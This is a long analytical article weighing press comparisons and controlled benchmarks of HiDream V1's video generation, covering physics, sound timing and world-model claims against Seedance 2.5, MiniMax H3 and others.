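雷峰网 tested HiDream V1 against ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, giving all three the same picture and Chinese prompt for each scene and requesting 10 seconds of video with native sound. The scenes were a cook setting a wok alight, a drummer ending a show and a hand opening a can of cola. The test checked whether the wok burned before the wine went in, a drum sounded before a stick landed, or the cola fizzed before the ring pull opened. It also checked whether the cola moved like a liquid in the hand.

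Each product ran on its own platform with its default prompt processing on. The files that came back differed a good deal:

| | HiDream V1 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | HiHarness | 即梦 (Jimeng) | MiniMax Design |
| Resolution | 1,920 × 1,080 | 1,280 × 720 | 2,560 × 1,440 |
| Frames per second | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Wok clip | 10.07 s | 8.00 s | 7.96 s |
| Drummer clip | 7.93 s | 8.00 s | 7.96 s |
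| Cola clip | 10.07 s | 8.00 s | 7.96 s |

Seedance's files are labelled as 60 frames a second, but the spacing of the frames shows a true rate of 24. MiniMax's picture has four times as many pixels as Seedance's, partly because of platform settings, since Seedance 2.5 can also produce 1080p. 虎嗅 had the same problem in its August comparison of the same two rivals, *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), and warned readers not to attribute every difference in sharpness to the models.

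The difference in length matters more for a test of timing. In the wok scene, HiDream V1's clip was two seconds longer than its rivals' and showed the same events, so the other two may seem rushed partly because they are shorter.

### The flaming wok

In the prompt, a cook splashes a ladle of cooking wine into a hot wok. The oil crackles, and orange and blue flames rise. The cook then tosses noodles, red pepper and spring onion three times, tips them into an empty white bowl and taps the ladle on the rim of the wok. The reporter measured parts of the clips with software and some help from an AI model.

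| | HiDream V1 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 2.4 s (ladle returns to the wok) | 0.25 s (wine goes in) | – |
| Sound | 2.5 s (crackle at its loudest) | 0.54 s | 2.26 s |
| Flame | 2.6 s (growing fastest) | 0.58 s | 1.5 s |
| Largest share of the picture on fire | 36.2% | 54.7% | 30.6% |
| Time for the food to reach the bowl | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.42 s |

The events in HiDream V1's clip come in the right order, about a tenth of a second apart, and 雷峰网 praises the clip warmly. However, the times are rounded to a tenth of a second, so each gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 seconds. The reporter also timed different moments for different models. For HiDream V1, the table lists when the flame grew fastest. A flame starts before that, so this one may have started closer to the crackle or even before it.

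The action at 2.4 seconds in HiDream V1's clip is not the wine landing, either. The wine goes in and nothing happens at first. The ladle leaves the picture and comes back, and the fire rises only when the cook begins to toss the wok, although the prompt asked for fire before tossing. The result is still believable, because cooks on gas stoves often light the vapour by tilting the wok towards the burner.

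MiniMax H3's clip has a clearer error. The flame appears at 1.5 seconds, but the matching crackle comes at 2.26. 雷峰网 puts the gap at about half a second, though its figures give 0.76 seconds. Viewers notice much smaller delays than either. The fire also burns to one side of the wok, away from the food, which the reporter considers the worse fault because the flame is separated from its fuel. The flame goes out after 0.6 seconds, which is very short for burning wine.

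Seedance 2.5 shows the events in the right order but squeezes them into the first 0.6 seconds. Half of the wine misses the wok, which the reporter forgives as street-kitchen style. Flames then cover much of the picture for more than four seconds, half the length of the clip, and hide most of the tossing. Someone choosing between two clips might well prefer the one with the bigger fire, even though the fire hides the hardest part of the scene to generate.

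The noodles show the clearest difference between the three models. In HiDream V1's clip, they loosen as they rise and roll into the bowl in a stream, and a few pieces of spring onion still cling to the wok at 9.3 seconds. Seedance's noodles move as a sticky lump. MiniMax's hardly change shape on the way to the bowl. Their stiffness is the main fault; their speed alone would not be suspicious, since anything that falls 30 centimetres lands in a quarter of a second.

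The analysis of the wok clips omits the number of tosses and the final tap on the rim, so it is a better check of the fire and the noodles than of whether each model followed the whole prompt.

### The drummer's finale

The drummer has to hit the red snare drum twice, then the black toms on the left and right, then the bass drum once with the pedal, and finally two gold cymbals with crossed arms. On that last stroke, the stage lights turn from blue to red and the crowd cheers. Each instrument has its own sound, so a listener can check every stroke separately.

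Seedance 2.5 handled the opening best. Its soundtrack has only background noise for the first 0.45 seconds. The volume first jumps at 0.47 seconds, less than one frame before the sticks first reach the drum at 0.5 seconds.

The clip ends without the cymbal crash the prompt called for. At 4.66 seconds the sticks come down beside the snare and a tom and miss the cymbals. The stroke sounds like a thud, with about 43% of its energy below 120 hertz and almost none above 6,000. About 50 milliseconds later the drummer's arms are at their lowest point. In the next frame they are fully raised, the lights are red and the camera is closer. The picture changes 11.3 times as much between those two frames as it typically does from one frame to the next. No drummer can move that fast, so the reporter concludes that the model cut to a new shot and skipped the cymbal stroke.

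A low rumble follows, like the boom in a film trailer, and the crowd is not audible until after 6.5 seconds. Seedance's soundtrack also has nothing above about 7.9 kilohertz, which dulls the drums. The product may generate its audio at 16,000 samples a second, since digital sound at that rate cannot contain frequencies above 8 kilohertz.

HiDream V1's clip was the only one of the three drummer clips without a cut or sudden jump. The strokes come in the right order, and the sound of each matches where and when it lands. The drummer's face and two sticks stay the same throughout. On the last stroke, at about 4 seconds, the sound spreads from low to high frequencies, as a real cymbal's does.

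However, a cymbal also sounds at the start, before the drummer has moved. The scene was meant to test for this fault, which HiDream V1 produced even though HiDream.ai advertises joint generation as a cure for badly timed sound. The training material may be the cause. Most clips of drummers come from the middle of a song, when a cymbal is already ringing, so a model could learn to start with that sound. An editor could remove the early cymbal by muting the first moment of the clip, while fixing Seedance's missing stroke would require a new clip.

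Two details of HiDream V1's ending are less clear than the praise suggests. 雷峰网 writes that the lights change about 200 milliseconds after the last stroke, but if the stroke comes at about 4 seconds and the lights begin to change at 4.5, the delay is closer to half a second. The reporter also describes the drummer's arms as fully spread, although the prompt asked for crossed arms.

### Six clips without a rival

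智东西 used more varied scenes but took no measurements. Three of the scenes test how the model interprets a request: the tired man and the dog, the 7-second cat clip, and the rap with a missing character. The missing character was 音, which turns "low" into "bass" in a line about bass booming into the listener's chest. The performer's lip movements matched the completed line.

The other three scenes test movement:

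- In the first, one hand holds a screw while the other drives it into a board. The screwdriver stays on the screw, which sinks gradually as it turns.
- In the second, a basketball player steps back and makes a three-point shot in the last moments of a game. The reporters found the player's muscles and the ball's flight and spin realistic, but some of the players shifted position slightly at the end.
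- In the third, eight runners start a 100-metre race, spread out, and finish with two almost level. No limbs pass through one another, and the footsteps fit the runners' pace.

智东西 reports only one visual fault, the shift in the basketball clip. One would expect such a fault in a crowded scene, because the players keep blocking one another from view and the model has to track where each one was.

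Some of the praise covers things the reporters could not have judged by watching. A screw with a 2-millimetre thread takes ten full turns to sink 2 centimetres, but the reporters do not give the number of turns or the depth. A top sprinter takes more than four steps a second, so the eight in the race make over 30 footfalls a second, more than one for every frame of the video. A viewer can tell that the general rhythm is right but cannot match each sound to a foot.

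In the basketball and race tests, the model continued the scenes from a single picture, with prompts that described what should happen. 智东西 concludes that the model showed a strong ability to predict, but it had to find a believable way to reach an outcome it was given, which is difficult but is not the same as predicting one.

### Demonstrations against "model A"

A third article, 新智元's *刚刚 中国AI占领全球前四* (2026), presents several clips as real comparisons on the same prompts. It identifies the rivals only as model A and model B. In model A's clip of a moving racing car, the back of the car turns into the front. When two hands push open an old castle door, model A distorts the scene, and model B makes the door open against the push. HiDream V1 avoids these mistakes, and its door creaks in time with the hands.

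Without the rival models' names, nobody can repeat the comparison, and those models may have been old or cheap. The clips show that HiDream V1 can produce these scenes, but they provide almost no evidence that it beats its current competitors.

The article also includes demonstrations without a competing model's clip for comparison. In one, an astronaut blows on a floating ball of water, which wobbles and becomes round again. The astronaut then pulls it back with a finger and drinks it. In another, a boy works a hand pump, and the water gushes and thins with each stroke. In a third, a large and a small iron ball fall side by side and land almost together. This is a limited test of gravity, because the balls would also land together if gravity in the video were half its real strength.

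In another clip, a tennis ball, a glass marble and a lump of modelling clay drop onto a table. The tennis ball bounces high, the marble bounces much less, and the clay flattens and stays put. This is what most people would expect, and 新智元 treats it as correct, but whether it is depends on what the table is made of. A tennis ball rebounds to a little over half the height it fell from. A marble can bounce higher than that on stone, but much lower on soft wood.

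### What a single clip can show

雷峰网 analyses one clip per model for each scene. In describing its method, it does not say how many clips it generated or whether it picked among them. 智东西 does not give the number of attempts either. These details matter because the same prompt and picture can produce a good clip on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

The Arena ratings give a sense of how much luck is involved. By those ratings Seedance 2.5 should win 55% of its pairings with HiDream V1. If the two models meet once on each of three scenes, the chance that HiDream V1 still wins at least two is:

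3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.43

A three-scene test would therefore put the lower-rated model ahead 43% of the time, even with perfectly fair judges.

Publishing only the best of several attempts also makes a model look more reliable than it is. If half of a model's clips are usable, a reporter who generates four and publishes the best will have a usable one 94% of the time. Even if the six clips in 智东西 were all first attempts and none had a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

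According to 新智元's article, the preprint PhysWeep tested three open video models. In two of them, the random seed, which sets the starting noise, influenced the movement more than the physical conditions in the prompt did, though the movement still looked natural. HiDream V1 is closed and was not one of the three, but the finding is a good reason not to conclude much from one attractive clip. Later in the article, 新智元 says that HiDream V1 delivers usable footage on the first attempt, but gives no count to support the claim.

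Repeating 雷峰网's test with ten clips of each scene from all three models would cost only about $137 at the median prices on Arena. 魏琳华's *想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026) rightly counts failed attempts and generation time when judging which model most reliably delivers a usable video. The November comparison covers Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0, but not HiDream V1.

### Who set the tasks, and who judged them

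The reporter at 雷峰网 wrote the three scenes to check HiDream V1's abilities, and judged the clips on planning, cause and effect, and the match between sound and picture, the same three strengths HiDream.ai advertises. Testing a company's claims is reasonable, but other tasks could have favoured a rival. For example, Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds in one go, and none of the scenes required that.

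In 虎嗅's August test, results depended on the task. Seedance 2.5 followed camera instructions more exactly than MiniMax H3, which kept the space consistent but left out most of the requested shots. But in the drummer scene, Seedance skipped the most important action in the prompt. 虎嗅 declared no overall winner, and both models failed its hardest task, making multi-camera video for training robots.

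A test of physics could also have used a stronger model than MiniMax H3 for comparison. An earlier 雷峰网 article, published on 1 September, said H3 was not the best model at simulating physics, though it was important for its open weights.

The reporters knew which model had made each clip. This could affect a judgment such as whether noodles look appetising, but it hardly affects the measured time of a drumbeat, so the timings in 雷峰网 are more reliable than its subjective judgments.

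Default prompt processing also limits the conclusions. 雷峰网 acknowledges that it compared finished products, not the underlying models. If HiDream V1's noodles move better, the reason could be the video generator or a planner that added a sentence about how noodles fall. A test could separate these causes by giving all three generators the same finished shot plan and turning off further rewriting.

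The reports are also suspiciously similar in timing and content. 网易's *实测智象HiDream-O1-Video视频模型* (2026), an early posting of the test by 智东西, went up at 19:31 on 17 September, the day of HiDream.ai's international release. The 雷峰网 comparison appeared on the same portal about an hour later. 庆福's column followed the next morning and opened with the same sequence of rival launches as 智东西's test. Both 庆福 and 新智元 use a racing car whose engine note drops as it passes. 智东西 and 新智元 describe the model's handling of gravity, collisions, inertia and light in the same four phrases.

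The most likely explanation is that HiDream.ai gave several outlets early access and the same briefing material. This is common at product launches and does not show that the company paid for the articles. 智东西 discloses no commercial tie. But the four articles should not count as four independent opinions. The 雷峰网 comparison deserves the most weight because it names the rivals, publishes timings that others can check, and reports an embarrassing fault in HiDream.ai's model.

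### What voters would miss

Reporters' main advantage over voters is that they can slow a clip down. Someone who watches the drummer once at normal speed may take Seedance's jump for a deliberate edit and enjoy the boom that follows. Watching frame by frame reveals that the cymbal stroke is missing. The early cymbal in HiDream V1's clip is also easy to overlook, because a cymbal seems natural at a concert.

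A reporter's description is also more useful than an Elo rating to someone choosing a model, because it includes specific faults, such as noodles that came out as a solid block or a soundtrack that lacked high notes. An advertising studio could check its own clips for those faults. One example doesn't show how often they occur, so the studio would need many clips made from the same prompts to find out.

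### Tests by users

Ordinary users could supply some of that repetition. A few searches, only one of them in English, found no independent user tests of HiDream V1. A more thorough search might find some, particularly on Chinese video sites.

HiDream V1 was still in internal testing at launch, so anyone who wanted to generate the drummer clip fifty times and count how often the cymbal came early would have needed HiDream.ai's permission. By contrast, people could download the company's open image model, run it as often as they liked and publish their complaints.

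## Controlled tests of physics and sound

HiDream.ai says HiDream V1 generates movement that follows physical laws. Votes and press tests can't settle this because they mostly show whether a clip looks right. A controlled test gives every model the same starting point and checks the result against a known answer or a stated law. Searches of the web and of preprints found no score for HiDream V1 on any such benchmark, for physics or for sound.

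### Comparing a clip with a real event

The most direct test of physics is to film a real event, show a model the opening, and compare its continuation with what happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark, which does this with 66 filmed experiments on solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck placed partway along a row of falling dominoes interrupts the chain. In another, a kettlebell is dropped onto a pillow, and a companion test uses a piece of paper instead. These scenes are unusual, so it is harder for a model to succeed by copying a familiar pattern.

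Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos. An image-to-video model receives the frame at the three-second mark and a description of the scene, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. In the domino test, that frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

The cameras never move, so software can find movement by looking for pixels that change between frames. The simplest of the benchmark's four measures is:

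spatial overlap = area that moves in both clips ÷ area that moves in either clip

Suppose a rolling ball crosses 100 small squares of the picture in the real clip and 80 in the generated one, with 60 squares in common. The overlap is 60 ÷ (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. A second measure also accounts for when the movement happens, and a third for how much movement there is at each place. The fourth is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two clips.

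Even two real takes never match exactly, so the second take sets the ceiling. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, apply this ceiling to each clip separately:

clip score = (spatial + spatiotemporal + weighted spatial + pixel accuracy) ÷ 4

Each of the first three terms is the generated clip's overlap with the first real take, divided by the overlap between the two real takes. Pixel accuracy is the difference between the two real takes, divided by the difference between the generated clip and the first take. No term can exceed 1. If the real takes of the ball overlap by 0.8 and the generated clip overlaps the first take by 0.5, the spatial term is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. If the other terms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, the four average 0.44, and the clip scores 44 points out of 100.

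Rädsch and colleagues also corrected the test material. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips, including one that did not indicate how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a duck. They excluded movement unrelated to the experiment from the scoring of 59 clips.

### The newest scores

The best model in the original study scored 29.5 under the older formula. The table gives results on the revised benchmark. Its November figures come from *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026).

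| System | Score | Reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2 (14B) | 55.0 | November |
| FLUX 3 [large], best of eight clips | 54.7 | November |
| Odyssey 3 Pro, best of eight clips | 54.7 | November |
| FLUX 3 [large] | 51.1 | November |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 | November |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | June |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | June |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | June |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | June |

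O'Mahony and colleagues name only the strongest recent entries on the public leaderboard, so HiDream V1 could still appear lower down.

K2V is a planning method for an existing video model. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans how the scene should develop and directs an image editor to draw a series of keyframes, each based on the one before. The video model, here Wan2.2, then fills in only the movement between them. This raised Wan2.2's score by 22.8 points without further training.

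The result makes HiDream.ai's emphasis on planning more credible, but HiDream V1 reportedly writes its plan in words, and changing only the wording of prompts has had mixed effects. When Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's prompts to suit each model, Sora 2's score rose from 15.7 to 26.5, while Wan2.2's fell from 34.8 to 32.2. Another model, Cosmos3-Nano, gained about one point when the language model Opus 4.8 expanded its prompts.

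Sora 2 gained so much partly because the new prompts stopped it from moving the camera. HiDream V1 chooses camera movements in its shot plan, so a tester would have to keep the camera still. Otherwise, a slow camera move towards the dominoes would count as movement across the whole picture and lower the score even if the dominoes fell correctly.

Scores for closed models should include the test date because they can change over time. On the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, shortly after its release, and averaged 15.7 in April 2026.

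Comparison with a recording also has a weakness, because an event can have more than one realistic outcome. *PSC-Gen* (2026) gives a lit candle as an example of the metric's limits. A generated flame can flicker naturally and still lose points because no two flames flicker alike, so a candle is a less fair test than dominoes.

Running HiDream V1 through all 198 clips would cost about $192 at its median price on Arena. The main obstacle at launch was access.

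### Checking laws without a recording

Other benchmarks test whether a clip obeys physical laws without comparing it to real video. In VideoPhy-2, people or multimodal language models judge clips of everyday actions, according to *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). This covers far more scenes than anyone could film, but a verdict of "implausible" doesn't show how large the error is.

The choice of test can change how impressive an improvement looks. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) presents a method that raised Wan2.2's score from 39.2 to 57.3 on the earlier VideoPhy benchmark, which relies on judgments, but only from 38.3 to 44.9 on Physics-IQ. The scales differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but reporting only the VideoPhy result would make the method look much better.

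PVBench replaces many of the judgments with measurements. Each of its 600 scenes has a text version and an image version, and every model generates ten-second clips at 720p. Specialised vision models estimate the position, size and speed of objects, and software checks whether, for example, momentum and energy are conserved. PVBench scores 25 physical qualities, 17 of them by measurement alone.

Chen and colleagues tested both of the rivals that 雷峰网 had compared with HiDream V1. These are some of their image-to-video scores, out of 100:

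| Quality | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt and image | 96.8 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 67.7 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| Geometry | 50.3 | 48.9 | 40.9 |
| Continuous motion | 54.4 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| Mechanics and conservation laws | 29.0 | 20.1 | 24.0 |

MiniMax H3 is a far better model than the older Wan2.1 by most standards, but it scored lower on mechanics. Some of the shortfall could be measurement error, because the vision models estimate distances and speeds from the picture. Even so, the models rank differently on mechanics than on prompt following. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 both rank above HiDream V1 in Arena's votes, but those rankings can't be used to predict how HiDream V1 would score on this test.

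PVBench uses a multimodal language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as a change from solid to liquid. Such judges may be unreliable. *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), a study of video models in scenes unlike their training data, compares several multimodal judges with human reviewers. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the reviewers 76.7% of the time, slightly less than the 78.3% that a judge would have reached by calling every clip unrealistic. PVBench's questions are narrower, which may make them easier, and Chen and colleagues report that its physical scores generally agree with human ratings.

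### Testing sound and picture together

*VABench* (2025), a benchmark published at CVPR in 2026, scores sound and picture together. Models generate clips from text or an image, and a separate task tests stereo sound. The scenes range from animals and music to "synchronous physical sounds". Automatic measures compare text, picture and sound with one another and check timing and lip movements. A multimodal model also answers prepared questions about each clip.

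Its published results cover models from 2025 and compare three joint generators, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.5, with staged systems. The joint generators did better overall, especially on human voices, which were difficult for every system. This supports HiDream.ai's case for joint generation in general. But a staged pair, Kling with the audio model MMAudio, beat Sora 2 on how well the sound matched both the text and the picture, so joint generation does not guarantee a better match.

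A starting image also made the models more consistent, particularly on physical sounds. All the votes and press tests of HiDream V1 used a starting image, so they may show its sound under favourable conditions.

The supplement to *VABench* looks at three physical effects more closely:

- **Passing vehicles.** The researchers asked for an aeroplane flying past at night and inspected the spectrogram, a chart of pitch over time. Veo 3 produced the clearest Doppler shift. Sora 2's was weaker, which they considered believable for a plane so far away.
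- **Thunder.** In clips from Veo 3, Wan 2.5 and the Kling–MMAudio pair, thunder followed visible lightning. The researchers left out thunder at the very beginning of the clips, however.
- **Stereo.** They asked for waves on the left and seagulls on the right. No model separated them properly, and Wan 2.5's two channels were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9998.

These checks are weaker than they appear. In another example, Veo 3 generated two racing cars, and the researchers praised a pitch curve that rose for about a second and a half before falling. The engine note of a car passing at a steady speed only falls. A rise would require the car to accelerate or the engine to rev higher, and the researchers did not report the car's speed. The thunder test checks the order of events but not the delay between them. It also excludes the moment when HiDream V1 made its clearest sound error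 in the press tests, a cymbal heard before the drummer moved.

A stricter test would specify the distance to the lightning in the prompt. Thunder from a strike 686 metres away should arrive two seconds after the flash, and a program could measure the delay. Repeating the test at several distances would show whether a model adjusts the delay to the distance or has only learned that thunder follows lightning.

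### Do video generators learn physics?

Researchers disagree about what success on these tests would mean, and Motamed and colleagues set out both positions. Supporters argue that a model can't predict how a video continues unless it learns that objects fall and that juice colours the water it is poured into. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on video can't act on objects and see what happens, so it struggles to separate causes from coincidences, and that it can produce realistic clips by repeating common patterns.

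The sceptics' evidence comes largely from tests in unfamiliar situations. In 2024, Kang and colleagues used simple synthetic worlds to study whether larger scale would help video models learn classical mechanics, and reported failures outside the training distribution. For instance, a model might correctly show balls moving at the speeds it was trained on but get faster ones wrong, whereas a model that had learned the law itself would get both right. *Dreaming in Distribution*, a newer study of unfamiliar scenes that tested models including Wan 2.7 and Cosmos3-Super, also supports the sceptics. Its human reviewers must have found about 78% of the clips they reviewed unrealistic.

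O'Mahony and colleagues add a theoretical reason, based on work by Liu and colleagues. Some problems require a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. Physical events are often like this, since where a ball ends up after five bounces depends on the first four. A diffusion model that processes a whole clip at once can carry out only as many dependent steps as its network has layers, and according to Liu and colleagues, more denoising rounds do not remove this limit. K2V avoids the limit by drawing the keyframes one after another. The argument would apply to HiDream V1 if it denoises whole clips together, but HiDream.ai has not said whether it does.

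Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Veo 3 could solve visual tasks it had not been trained for, and called video models "zero-shot learners and reasoners". This is good evidence that video training teaches general skills, because a model that had only stored familiar clips should fail at new tasks. It is weaker evidence that video training teaches physics, because a model can solve a visual puzzle without being able to predict a collision.

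The rise in Physics-IQ scores also favors the supporters' view, but Rädsch and colleagues point out that developers now use the benchmark as a target, so some of the gain may be specific to it. K2V's result suggests a position between the two sides. Wan2.2 could fill in believable movement between correct keyframes, but did much worse when it had to work out the whole event itself. It seems to have learned much more about how things move over short intervals than about where a chain of events leads.

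### HiDream-O1-World on WBench

HiDream.ai has published controlled results for two related models. In August, it reported in *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* that HiDream-O1-World led the navigation board of WBench with 80.9 points and scored 73.3 for physics and 88.0 for consistency.

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can maintain a world while someone acts in it. Each case begins with an image and a description, followed by commands such as "move forward" or "turn left". Software reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and compares it with the path the commands should have produced. The navigation set contains 158 of the benchmark's 289 cases.

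The 80.9 covers more than navigation. *World-in-Context* (2026), which uses the same set, describes an overall average alongside scores for separate dimensions such as picture quality and physics. The table compares HiDream.ai's figures with those of some of the 20 models Ying and colleagues tested in May. The averages for those models are calculated here by weighting the five dimensions equally.

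| | HiDream-O1-World | Kling 3.0 | LingBot-World | Wan 2.7 | HY-World 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.9 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Control of movement | – | 70.3 | 79.8 | 66.0 | 87.5 |
| Consistency | 88.0 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
| Physics | 73.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 66.3 |

HiDream-O1-World leads by a small margin, and LingBot-World had already scored higher on consistency. HiDream.ai's release did not include the score for control of movement.

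The physics score is the average of two parts, causal fidelity and visual plausibility. For causal fidelity, a multimodal model checks for effects without causes and vanishing objects, then checks whatever the scene contains, such as fluids, collisions or reflections. For visual plausibility, another model checks for distorted shapes and objects that pass through each other. HiDream.ai says HiDream-O1-World beat the industry average by 12.7% on causal fidelity and 13.6% on visual plausibility. If that average refers to the 20 models in May, its scores were about 79.7 and 66.8. Wan 2.7, an ordinary video generator, scored 83.3 for causal fidelity, so HiDream-O1-World's lead in physics would come from fewer visual faults.

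Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between physics scores and picture quality across the 20 models. Motamed and colleagues had found no such link when they compared clips with real events. The difference may come from the method, since a judge that looks for visible faults is likely to favour polished video. Ying and colleagues' measures ranked the models much as 400 human annotators did, but human impressions of physics can also be wrong.

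These results are for the World model, not HiDream V1. HiDream.ai attributes the World model's stability to a memory of the scene's 3D structure, small adjustments the model makes to itself while running, and training on simulated collisions and fluids. It has not said that HiDream V1 has any of these. Both models use the UiT architecture, but models with the same architecture can perform very differently after different training. WBench also accepts ordinary video generators, such as Kling and Wan, so HiDream.ai could have HiDream V1 tested there too.

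### HiDream-O1-Embodied on RoboColiseum

The second result is further removed from video, as it comes from HiDream-O1-Embodied, HiDream.ai's model for robots. HiDream.ai announced on 8 September that the model had come first on the robustness board of RoboColiseum with a score of 0.692, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026).

RoboColiseum is a set of simulated robot tasks. Its robustness track tests whether a robot can still carry out simple instructions, such as picking up a block of a given colour, when the testers change the lighting, move the camera, degrade the image, reword the instruction or start the arm in a different position. A task earns partial credit for each completed step, so a score of 0.692 does not mean the robot finished 69.2% of its tasks.

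The simulation seems to be a reasonable stand-in for real robots. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task.

By October the model's robustness score had risen to 0.7978, according to a table in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). HiDream.ai may have entered an improved version. The model was now behind Paimon (0.8653) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (0.8042) on robustness, but second overall across four tracks. Its robustness score was only 0.09 lower than its score on the undisturbed instruction tasks, while GPT-6 Astra's was 0.19 lower. HiDream.ai had trained the model on noisy and incomplete images, which probably helped it cope with disturbance.

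RoboColiseum scores a robot's actions, and HiDream V1 does not control robots. GPT-6 Astra's result also shows that a model can do well on the track without being a video generator. A high score is therefore poor evidence that HiDream V1 can predict how a glass will break.

### Is HiDream V1 a world model?

A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, including in response to actions. Ying and colleagues write the interactive version as a formula:

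next observation ~ f(all observations so far, all actions so far)

Unlike HiDream-O1-World, HiDream V1 does not have this form, because a user who wants the boy at the pump to stop halfway has to ask for a new clip.

WBench partly works around this for ordinary generators by using the last frame of one clip, with the next command, to start another. HiDream V1 could work the same way, but a single frame leaves out much of the scene. If a cup has rolled out of view, the next clip has no information about where it went. Across the WBench models that accept text commands, control of movement fell by 33 points between the first turn and the fourth or later ones.

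It is not known whether HiDream V1 represents the state of a scene internally, even within one clip. 雷峰网 said that a video model is not in itself a complete world model. It described HiDream V1's part in the company's plan as adding time to static space, which is a fair description. The published evidence does not show that HiDream V1 is a world model on its own.

A tester could look for such evidence by adapting Physics-IQ's pillow experiment. They could give HiDream V1 the same picture of a pillow many times, changing only whether a kettlebell or a piece of paper falls on it, and measure how far the pillow sinks. The shot plan would have to leave out the outcome, because otherwise the test would measure the planner's prediction.
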